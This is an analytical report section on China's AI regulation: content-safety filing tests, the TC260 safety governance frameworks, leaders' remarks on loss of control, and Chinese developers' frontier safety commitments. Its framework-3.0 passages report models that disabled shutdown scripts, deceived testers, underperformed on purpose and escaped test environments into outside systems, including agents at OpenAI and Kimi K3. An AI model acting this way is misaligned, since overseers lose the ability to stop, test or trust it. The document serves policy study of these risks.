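| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, other banned content | 50 |
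| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine | 20 |

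Only three of the 31 risks are about protecting the state in a narrow sense: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. The list also includes terrorism and ethnic hatred, which most governments would worry about, although Chinese officials define both broadly. Seven risks concern individual rights, or 16 if discrimination is included, and five are commercial. Political control accounts for a minority of the list, but it has two and a half times as many questions per risk as copyright or privacy.

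None of the 31 listed risks is a catastrophic frontier risk. A request for a nerve agent recipe could fall under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", and a model ought to refuse it. But a company could fill its question bank without including any questions about pathogens, chemical weapons or hacking. The list also doesn't cover AI systems that deceive their operators or copy themselves.

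TC260-003's warning about long-term risks, malware and chemical weapons was weaker than its mandatory wording ("shall") suggests. The warning is in chapter 4, and the safety assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so companies never had to report on it.

TC260 had dropped the warning from the draft national standard, and Concordia AI notes that the final version did not restore it. The final text adds security checks that its predecessor lacked, such as regular inspection of the model for backdoors, meaning hidden triggers that make it misbehave. Two companion standards came out the same day, and one covers the labelled examples that developers use to train a model to behave. It requires at least 200 such examples per risk, but the share of all labelled data that must be about safety fell from 30 per cent in the draft to 3 per cent in the final version. TC260 seems to have wanted to cover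 every listed risk while keeping the burden acceptable to the industry.

### Who is exempt

The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company or university that uses its own model only internally does not have to file it. Several of China's leading AI lawyers, writing in *Science* with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek, describe exemptions for scientific research and for open-sourcing models, according to Concordia AI's summary. They credit these exemptions with helping innovation, but suggest "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks of misuse.

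The exemption for models used only inside a company makes good sense for content control, since those models won't spread rumours to the public. But it leaves a large gap in addressing frontier risk. A developer could use a very capable model for months to write code or run experiments before any member of the public saw it. The risks that the model might deceive its operators, copy itself to other machines or be stolen all begin during this internal use.

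One new set of rules does cover work inside companies and laboratories. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued measures on ethics review, described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Universities, research institutes and companies must set up AI ethics committees that review projects before they begin. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that qualification. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. An institution can pay a service centre to do either review, but the same centre can't do both for one project.

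In principle, such a committee could stop a dangerous experiment. It is unclear how often one will, because committees inside companies may be reluctant to block their employers' main products, and the supporting standards on how to assess risks were still being planned in the spring.

### Enforcement

The CAC's main power is to decide who can operate. By its own count, 302 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. The filing requirement appears to hinder providers without shutting them out of the market. The Carnegie Endowment likewise finds that China built the world's most extensive AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation.

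The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. One that began in April 2025 targeted face-swapping and voice-cloning tools that violated people's rights, as well as unlabeled AI content. In its first phase, officials removed the 3,500 AI products that Tse counts as a sign of seriousness, along with some 960,000 pieces of illegal content. This enforcement was vigorous, but it was aimed at small, abusive apps and shows little about how the CAC would treat a leading developer with a dangerous model.

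The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cap fines at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is very little for a large platform. For generative AI, the CAC can issue warnings, order corrections, punish offences under broader laws and suspend the service, the penalty a company would fear most.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely companies follow the standards between filings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. A company that releases a new version every few weeks has a strong incentive to decide that none of its updates is "important" enough to require another assessment.

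### New rules in 2026

The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, took effect in January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and oversight. It adds no duties for developers because, as Concordia AI points out, it is in the chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the government will do. The amendment may still affect developers indirectly because, as Wang notes, it raised the penalties for cybersecurity violations, and the generative AI measures rely on the Cybersecurity Law, among others, to punish offenders.

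The rules on AI companions, in force since July, apply to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exclude everyday tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft was broader, covering "human-like" AI in general. The narrower scope removes some of the uncertainty about how many chatbots the rules cover, although "continuous" still needs interpreting. According to Concordia AI, the draft also required a human to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. Companies would have struggled to do this for millions of users, and the final version instead requires them to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

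Protection for children became stricter. Providers must offer different modes for different age groups and get a parent's consent for users under 14. They may not offer minors virtual partners, family members or similar intimate relationships.

These rules address how talking to a chatbot every day affects people, rather than political speech or catastrophic capabilities. A chatbot could break them without saying anything a censor would object to. That counts against the strongest version of the control reading, which holds that binding duties cover only information and order, though a government worried about social stability would also have reasons to protect teenagers.

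China has guidance and plans for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings in early 2026 about OpenClaw, a popular agent. TC260 then published a 90-page report that lists 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about loss of control. If TC260 turns those recommendations into a standard that the CAC uses in filing, Chinese providers would face their first practical requirement related to that risk.

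### Could the same system test for dangerous capabilities?

The charge of censorship is largely correct as a description of what the system does now. Both the filing tests and the products support Wang's view that information control is built into Chinese AI. Wang cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, answered evasively, or repeated the government's position.

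Developers already have to register and submit a safety self-assessment. Ng, of Concordia AI, argued in 2024 that if regulators became concerned about AI and biological weapons, they could add tests for this to the assessment without a new agency or a new law. Regulators have since reused the system in much this way for companion chatbots and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, for labelling.

Officials also seem to be considering it. In an August 2024 interview reported by Concordia AI, Zhuang Rongwen, then the head of the CAC, promised safety testing standards, but the misuse he had in mind was leaked personal information, fake news and copyright violations. Plans for technical standards began to include frontier risks in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the combination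 of AI and biology as risks.

The most specific proposal came in November 2026 from the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to take over, roll back or shut down a system. Contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and CAICT, among others. The report states that it does not represent the position of any institution or country, so it shows that the CAC is willing to host such proposals but is weaker evidence that the CAC will require these measures.

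Ng's reply is right about the legal machinery. The tests themselves would have to change much more than it implies.

The 90 per cent threshold allows a model to give 100 bad answers in 1,000. Random sampling loosens it further, because a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89 per cent would pass a single check about one time in six. This may be tolerable for stereotypes or copyright, but even one complete and correct set of instructions for a biological weapon could be too many.

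Keywords and classifiers wouldn't help much. They can spot a banned name, but judging whether a laboratory protocol would work takes a biologist, probably one with access to secret information. Testers would also have to examine the model with its refusals removed, since a determined attacker would try to remove them. The present checks only measure how the model behaves with its refusals in place.

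Filing would also have to happen earlier. It now takes place before a public launch, and by then a developer may have been using the model internally for months.

All of this is feasible, and China has a considerable head start because it already has a registry, a reporting procedure and a regulator that companies obey. But the CAC could have added at least a basic test for weapons questions at any time since 2023, and TC260 deleted a sentence on the subject. Officials probably thought such risks were too remote to justify the burden on companies that were trying to catch up, though that explanation becomes less convincing as Chinese models improve.

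### The debate over a general AI law

A national AI law could impose duties on developers as well as on services offered to the public. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft law, but the 2025 plan mentioned only "advancing legislative work" for AI's healthy development. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the expert drafts, denied that this was a retreat and argued that China would first pass small, targeted rules and amend existing laws, such as the one on road traffic, while building towards a comprehensive law. Concordia AI found this plausible, and the companion rules are consistent with it.

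Scholars have kept writing drafts in the meantime. Ng wrote in 2024 that two early ones, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and from Zhang's group at the China University of Political Science and Law, included special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. The size-based requirements would have singled out the most capable models, although size is a crude measure of danger.

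A group at Nanjing University published a third draft in April 2026. It is 13 pages long, while the others are about 30 pages each, and it leaves the detail to later regulations. It would ban some uses outright, including terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors, and would give separate duties to developers, providers, deployers and users. It also has a high-risk category for systems whose capabilities could cause systemic harm. Concordia AI lists these capabilities as large-scale dissemination, automated decision-making, deep synthesis, social mobilisation and spread across borders. Even in this draft by independent scholars, "capability" mostly means the power to spread information and influence people. The lead author, Chen Kun, has proposed a separate law on risk regulation, which would be the more natural place for rules on weapons or loss of control.

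Two articles in state media that same month argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law because any statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

Official statements have since shifted toward faster legislation. In July 2026 China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China intended to speed up legislation. Later that month an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the AI law itself and linked it to AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委* ("AI Law: the NDRC"). A group at Zhejiang University published another expert draft in October.

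On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reports that the plan also includes laws on data, computing power and algorithms, rules for important applications, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Wang gave no date, and the promise alone is weak evidence that a law is close, given how the 2023 plan turned out. The life-cycle standards would still matter because they would cover training and internal use, which the filing system now largely leaves alone.

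## Catastrophic risk in China's safety frameworks and leaders' speeches

Most of what Chinese officials have published on catastrophic AI risk is in non-binding documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has released every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. China's top leaders addressed the subject later and have said much less about it. Their statements still matter a lot because ministries take their priorities from the leadership and don't have to take them from TC260.

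### Three versions of the framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) devotes one sentence to loss of control, warning that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It lists this risk last among the "ethical" risks, after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. Concordia AI described the document's treatment of frontier risks as substantial. That description fits the entry on weapons, which is longer and more concrete, but overstates the coverage of loss of control.

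TC260 expanded the scenario in version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the new version adds that AI could make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it starts to acquire resources and seek power. It also adds a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). An expert wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

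TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, shifts the emphasis from what AI might do one day to what models have reportedly done. To complete a task, a model may take system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working after users told them to shut down. Others noticed they were being tested and did worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done. Still others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

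TC260 doesn't name the companies, but the last example fits a July 2026 incident described in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* ("Preventing AI 'Loss of Control': How China and the US Can Cooperate"; 郑, 2026). During an internal test of hacking ability at OpenAI, agents escaped their isolated environment, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and read some private data.

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 goes further and says that AI already shows signs of "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in which AI systems help improve AI systems. It asks for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control.

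| Risk | 2024 version | Main changes since |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might copy itself and seek power | 2025: a sudden leap in intelligence could come first. 2026: some models have resisted shutdown and deceived testers |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | AI could help non-experts design and make them | 2025: extremists could get weapons knowledge from AI that looks up documents |
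| Cyberattack | Attackers could use AI as a tool | 2026: AI agents could start attacks themselves |
| Open models | Flaws in a base model spread to products built on it | 2025: criminals could train "malicious models". 2026: users can remove safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |
| Labour | AI may change "traditional views on employment" | 2025: demand for traditional labour could fall sharply |

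Version 2.0 includes a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) highlight this warning and think it may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with both civilian and military uses during training.

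The treatment of cyberattacks changed the most between the first and third versions. In 2024 TC260 listed ways an attacker might use AI, such as cracking passwords or writing phishing emails. In 2026 it gave cyberattacks their own category. It warned that attackers can now order a complex attack in plain language, and that defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail altogether. An agent with a legitimate task may also attack another system because that is the quickest way to finish. TC260 adds that countries' uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of cyber power between them, a concern more about rival states than about AI. The day before the release, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

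Version 3.0 criticises both open and closed models. Someone can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer can't fix every copy. The rules inside a closed model are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Both criticisms are accurate, and the second suits China's interests because its developers release many of their best models openly.

The most visible addition in 2026 concerns AI agents, which have their own category of risks and a nine-page management framework, the longest appendix. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains the addition in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again"), which reproduces an interview on state television. Wen says that models used to answer questions but have carried out tasks since late 2025, so mistakes made online can now do damage in the physical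 world.

### Countermeasures

TC260 divides AI risks into classes and matches each class with a set of technical measures. Sheehan and Singer regard this pairing as the core of the framework. It also makes the framework's weak points easy to find, because a reader can look up what a developer should do about each risk.

The 2024 version has three measures against biological weapons. Developers should keep sensitive data on such weapons out of the training material, limit the service to what the user needs and cut features that people might abuse, and get better at tracing how customers end up using the system. A developer who did all three would make a terrorist's work harder.

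Version 2.0 repeats the measure on training data but also describes how a terrorist could get the same knowledge through "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a system looks up documents while it answers. Removing a paper on nerve agents from the training data does little good if the system can find the paper when someone asks.

The 2024 version contains almost nothing on loss of control. The closest measure it proposes is efficient emergency controls on AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Such controls might help a power company whose AI system malfunctioned, but they wouldn't do much about a model that had copied itself onto servers elsewhere.

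Version 2.0 improves on this by saying that people should keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers should build "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. An off switch is a sensible precaution, but it only works if the system doesn't disable it, and a year later TC260 cited models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts. Testing has a similar problem, because a good result is weak evidence of safety if a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do. TC260 describes this behaviour as a new challenge to people's ability to interrupt AI systems and to the validity of safety tests.

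Neither of the two measures TC260 lists for "cyberspace risks" in the first version would stop a customer from using the model to launch a cyberattack on somebody else. One protects the model from tampering, and the other protects personal data.

Version 2.0's countermeasure for open models is for developers to do more to assess how flaws spread from them. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, but they consider the admission that people could misuse open models significant. In 2026, TC260 added a list of prohibited conduct for people who download and use such models, according to the 华侨网 interview. A ban in a non-binding document may influence companies that care about their reputation, but someone who wants to build a malicious model will presumably ignore it.

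In 2024, TC260 recommended a stronger measure than any of these, a register of AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" passed a certain threshold, with safety duties starting at the research and development stage. It didn't specify the threshold. Such a rule would cover powerful models that companies use only internally, whose absence is the largest gap in the filing system. Two years later, the binding rules contain no similar requirement.

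Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre under the CAC, told state television that regular professional testing was still lacking in areas such as contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On"), which carries his remarks, also quotes an official from a CAC research institute who describes a three-layer system: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out reviews and spot checks. Independent testers would improve on self-assessment, but Wang's list of gaps doesn't mention weapons or escape from control, so testing that fills those gaps could still miss both.

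### Grading the risks

The five-level risk scale in version 2.0 is based on what people use an AI system for, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. A regulator is meant to grade a system and then ask for precautions to match.

A hospital might use a simple model to decide which patients to treat first. This use is sensitive, so the model should get a fairly high grade even if it serves a single town. The grade would be higher if every hospital in the country used the model. A chatbot that suggests recipes to millions of people might get a low grade despite its scale, because its mistakes usually do little harm.

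The scale works less well for frontier risk. A developer's strongest unreleased model might have only a few hundred users, all of them employees working on ordinary software. It would rate high on intelligence but might look harmless on the other two factors, so its grade would depend on how much weight the regulator gave to intelligence.

Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as high-level and a bit bureaucratic. TC260 expects each sector's regulators to adapt it, which makes sense for hospitals, banks and cars. A general-purpose model doesn't belong to one sector, so it is unclear who would grade it. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors, and China National Radio's website (央广网) reports that it puts more emphasis on matching precautions to the level of risk.

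### Who the framework is for

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mostly for people in China. TC260 publishes an official English translation of each version, and the framework refers to China's international initiatives, which could mean its main purpose is diplomatic, as the influence reading would suggest. But in 2025 TC260 released it during the CAC's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, and a week later Chinese diplomats presented a different initiative to the UN General Assembly. The framework also has practical effects in China. Four months after the first version, TC260 had a draft plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content are now in force.

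TC260 released the third version at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) notes, and both earlier versions had come out during the same annual event. Chinese and American officials were due to discuss AI shortly afterward, but the annual schedule explains the timing, so the release need not have been a signal to Washington.

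The CAC may also have a bureaucratic motive. Geopolitechs suggests that the yearly updates help it keep its influence over AI policy, working through TC260's technical experts. That would give it a reason to cover every new risk under discussion, including those it has no immediate plan to regulate. People from the regulator worked alongside outside experts on version 3.0, which describes models deceiving their testers. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released") lists the CAC's own data and technology centre among the institutions that TC260 brought together to write it.

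### Emergency plans, weapons and agents

On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 published guidelines for AI emergencies that explain how to classify an AI security incident, grade its severity and respond. According to Concordia AI, they don't explicitly address frontier risks. Companies therefore got no specific plan for a model that escapes its developer's control, where a slow response could matter most.

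China's 2025 white paper on arms control outranks anything from TC260 because it sets out the central government's position. Concordia AI believes it is the first central policy document to mention AI risk in connection with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. The sections on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cyberspace don't mention AI as a risk, although TC260 had linked AI to risks in all three areas a year earlier. Perhaps the chemical weapons specialists took an interest in AI before their colleagues did.

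Biological risk has since become a higher priority. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had warned about AI and biology. This is more significant than another warning from TC260 would be, because the CAC writes binding rules, but it still falls far short of requiring developers to test their models.

The most practical step so far is a set of guidelines on AI agents, issued by the CAC and other agencies in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour, and at recovering from it. Users should have the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The Straits Times notes that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. This term covers failures that don't threaten humanity, such as an agent deleting the wrong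 files, but a developer who can reliably stop such an agent has learned something about stopping a more dangerous one.

### What leaders have said

In July 2024, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Party's Central Committee adopted a decision that called for AI safety oversight but did not describe the danger. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, told the Davos meeting that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely threat that people neglect. Concordia AI also quotes Ding's promise that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". It is hard to hold China to this promise because governments do not describe their own competition as reckless.

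The Politburo session of April 2025 went further and named specific mechanisms, such as early warning. In the summer of 2026, leaders began to speak openly about losing control of AI. In June, Premier Li Qiang warned at the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments put off regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). The OECD entry is an automatically generated summary of news coverage, so the quoted words may not be exactly Li's.

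Xi Jinping's first known mention of loss of control of AI came at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) on 17 July 2026. In the English version that MIRI quotes, he says governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked the authorities to pay close attention to "inherent and derivative risks" (内生和衍生风险).

Specialists were already using both expressions. TC260 had made "preventing loss of control" a principle ten months earlier, and version 2.0 already dealt with derivative risks, as Wen notes in the 华侨网 interview. The 2026 wording of the same principle in turn borrows from Xi. It repeats his list of measures (laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response) almost item for item and ends, as he did, with keeping AI under human control at all times (始终处于人类控制之下).

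This suggests that the people who prepare Xi's speeches know the technical documents, or consult the people who write them. It also makes version 3.0 weaker independent evidence of concern, because Chinese agencies routinely repeat the leader's latest phrases and TC260 would probably have included these whatever its experts thought. The box on models that deceive testers is better evidence, since TC260 didn't need that much detail to echo Xi's speech.

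### What "loss of control" means

The Chinese word for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), which people use for anything from a skidding car to a runaway budget. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the word in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes between a machine no longer working according to its rules or its operators' wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. A faulty robot arm that someone can still unplug is out of control only in the first sense.

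TC260 also uses the term "loss of control" loosely. In 2024 the term covered both a self-driving car that fails after an outside attack and an AI that tries to take over from humans. In version 2.0 of its framework, it also covered the spread of weapons knowledge.

Version 3.0 includes all the other meanings of "control" that Arcesati had in mind: political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. When attackers get past a model's guardrails, the harm TC260 mentions is that the model outputs "illegal information", which in China includes banned political speech. Whole sections deal with hacking. The document also lists foreign export controls as a risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

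But the principle on loss of control refers to agents whose behaviour gets out of control (智能体行为失控), and American safety researchers would recognise the examples elsewhere in the document, such as a model that sabotages its own off switch. So the technical officials do mean loss of control in the sense used in this reference, among other senses.

Xi's meaning is harder to establish. If he was using TC260's categories, "inherent" risks are flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment, which supports Arcesati's guess that he might have meant the models themselves. "Derivative" risks are wider effects on society, ethics and the environment, including, at the extreme, AI escaping human control. Wen's example of a derivative risk is the effect on employment. Xi's phrase could therefore refer to rogue AI, lost jobs or both, and listeners could interpret it according to their own concerns.

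Vaguer slogans are even weaker evidence. In 2025 Concordia AI read one essay's call for "safe, reliable, and controllable" technology as a hint of concern about loss of control. That reading may be right, but Chinese officials have applied the same slogan to many technologies that nobody expects to escape human control.

### Why leaders' concern rose

Xiaomeng Lu attributes the rise in concern to Chinese models becoming competitive. This fits the timing fairly well for the leaders, who began to speak about losing control of AI in 2026. It doesn't fit the timing for the experts, because TC260 included loss of control in its first framework in 2024, when Chinese developers were still clearly behind.

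AI was also becoming more capable worldwide over the same period. In May 2026, Sheehan told ChinaTalk that official thinking had changed largely because the technology had progressed, and second because groups within China had raised these issues and leaders had listened. If Sheehan is right, Beijing would have become more worried even if Chinese companies had fallen further behind.

The examples that officials chose fit Sheehan's account somewhat better. Chen Yixin worried about American models, and the escape that TC260 probably had in mind happened at an American company. A prominent Chinese case came only in August, after Xi's speech, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped from a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. But officials may simply find it easier to criticise foreign products, and Lu's account better explains why Xi made his remarks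 at an event full of potential foreign customers.

If Chinese leaders are worried because Chinese models are strong, they are likely to place demands on Chinese developers. If the strength of American models worries them instead, they may focus mostly on cyber defence and catching up, which is roughly what Chen recommended.

### Experts' warnings and leaders' commitments

The clearest statements about extinction and catastrophe come from experts, some of whom work closely with the state. Hong Yanqing, the legal scholar on TC260, considered the passages on extreme risk among the most important changes in version 2.0 and wrote that they brought existential risks "into policy considerations". In 2025 the World Internet Conference published a report with contributions from around 40 Chinese and foreign experts. According to Concordia AI, they warned of risks to "even human survival" and of losing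 control as AI approaches superintelligence.

Experts who accept the danger don't necessarily want AI development to slow down. 郑, writing in a Chinese business newspaper, treats the escapes in testing as established facts, the chance of a repeat in ordinary use as a judgment about risk, and a pause in research as a separate policy choice. 郑 supports stronger controls on the behaviour already seen but rejects a general pause. Version 3.0 is compatible with that position. In one sentence of its principles, TC260 makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and promises to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks.

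Leaders have committed themselves to less. Xi promised laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and China has made some progress on each. Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, which falls short of a commitment to pass it. The May guidelines call for developers to monitor their own agents. TC260 has issued emergency response guidelines, but they contain little about frontier risk.

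No Chinese leader has publicly said which capabilities would be too dangerous to release or who would have the authority to stop a developer. None has set a deadline for companies to test for those capabilities.

The framework could still have some force before any of that happens. Wen describes it as a ruler that regulators can measure a company against, even though it isn't mandatory. If a Chinese developer ignored the passages on deception and shutdown and then had an accident, it would have difficulty convincing the CAC that it hadn't been warned.

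## Safety testing and commitments by Chinese AI developers

Official concern about frontier risk has begun to influence the companies that train China's most capable models, though late and unevenly. Until 2026, the evidence for this was mostly pledges that nobody enforced. In the second half of 2026, ByteDance set up a team for frontier risks, and DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its strongest models. Most of their Chinese competitors still publish very little about what harm their models could do if misused.

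### What the companies promised

Chinese developers' most demanding promise is in the international commitments from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies have signed them, including China's Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

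A company keeps this promise by publishing a *frontier safety policy*, a plan that says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if a model has them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. Eight of the 20 signatories had not, including five of the 17 from outside China. The Chinese companies' record was worse, but three companies are a small sample.

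In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed China's own version of such commitments under the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body. They promised to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public" and to keep testing afterwards. The tests include checks on alignment and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies also promised a procedure for fixing vulnerabilities.

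These testing commitments do not mention any dangerous capabilities. A company could arguably meet them by running the content tests it already needs for filing, which helps explain why Singer and Colville interpreted the same pledge so differently.

The version that CnAISDA issued in July 2025 is a little more specific. It asks companies to do more to assess "risks related to the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues describe as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one.

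DeepSeek's absence from the new list of signatories is hard to interpret. The company had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, though it did not publish the results. The Seoul record also suggests that a company can sign without doing much to follow through.

### What CnAISDA lacks

CnAISDA took over the commitments but has few ways to check whether anyone keeps them. In Chinese it is called a "research network", which is more accurate than "association" because it links existing institutions. These include the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and Tsinghua University, and it uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Its leading figures, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, all had influence in Beijing before it existed.

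One surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support, or may be there to argue for development among people who mostly worry about safety.

The British and American institutes test models from companies in their own countries for risks such as helping users with hacking or biological weapons. They also research questions such as how a developer could make a structured case that its system won't cause a catastrophe. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that CnAISDA showed few signs of taking on such work and that its main job was to represent China abroad. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing bodies, so CnAISDA's network structure doesn't by itself show a lack of seriousness. The important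 difference is that no one at CnAISDA is responsible for testing Chinese models.

Some of its members do test models. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, comes closest to a state tester. In February 2026 it released a second version of its AI safety benchmark. Concordia AI calls this the most comprehensive overhaul since the benchmark began in 2024 and notes that it adds tests for frontier risks. Companies register to take part, and CAICT runs the tests in June and July, then issues certificates.

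In an earlier round of testing, CAICT assessed 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and rated two of them high risk. It was concerned partly with how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code, which is a better measure of danger than whether the model contains information about hacking. According to ChinAI, CAICT anonymised most of the results, so customers could not tell which models to avoid. Because the tests are voluntary and most results are anonymous, they give developers useful feedback but little reason to delay a launch.

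The state's newer testing effort may not change this. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These two problems matter to customers but are not frontier risks.

### The Shanghai framework and its tests

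In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the most detailed Chinese guide to frontier risk. It uses two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks an unacceptable risk. Developers can release a model below the yellow line, in the green zone, and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, they should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. In the red zone, they should suspend development or release.

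Before training a model, a developer using the framework would predict its capabilities from the planned scale of training. The developer would then test the model before release and monitor how people use it afterwards. For biology, one red line is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful agents. The suggested tests include WMDP-Bio, which measures hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which measures how well a model does biology research tasks. A high score on either would be a reason to investigate further, though neither test can show that a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help.

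The lab then tested recent leading models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. All the models were in the green or yellow zones, and none crossed a red line. This was reassuring in 2025, although the lab had helped to set the lines. The yellow zone is a particular problem for Chinese developers, because a company can't control who uses a model after people have downloaded its weights.

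An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, includes newer models and adds practical ways to reduce each risk. It covers five risk areas but leaves out collusion and, more significantly, biological and chemical risks. The remaining areas mostly concern what AI systems might do on their own.

The framework is voluntary, and its publishers offered it as an example for others to adopt. It could become part of official standards, since the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

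### Concordia AI's risk monitor

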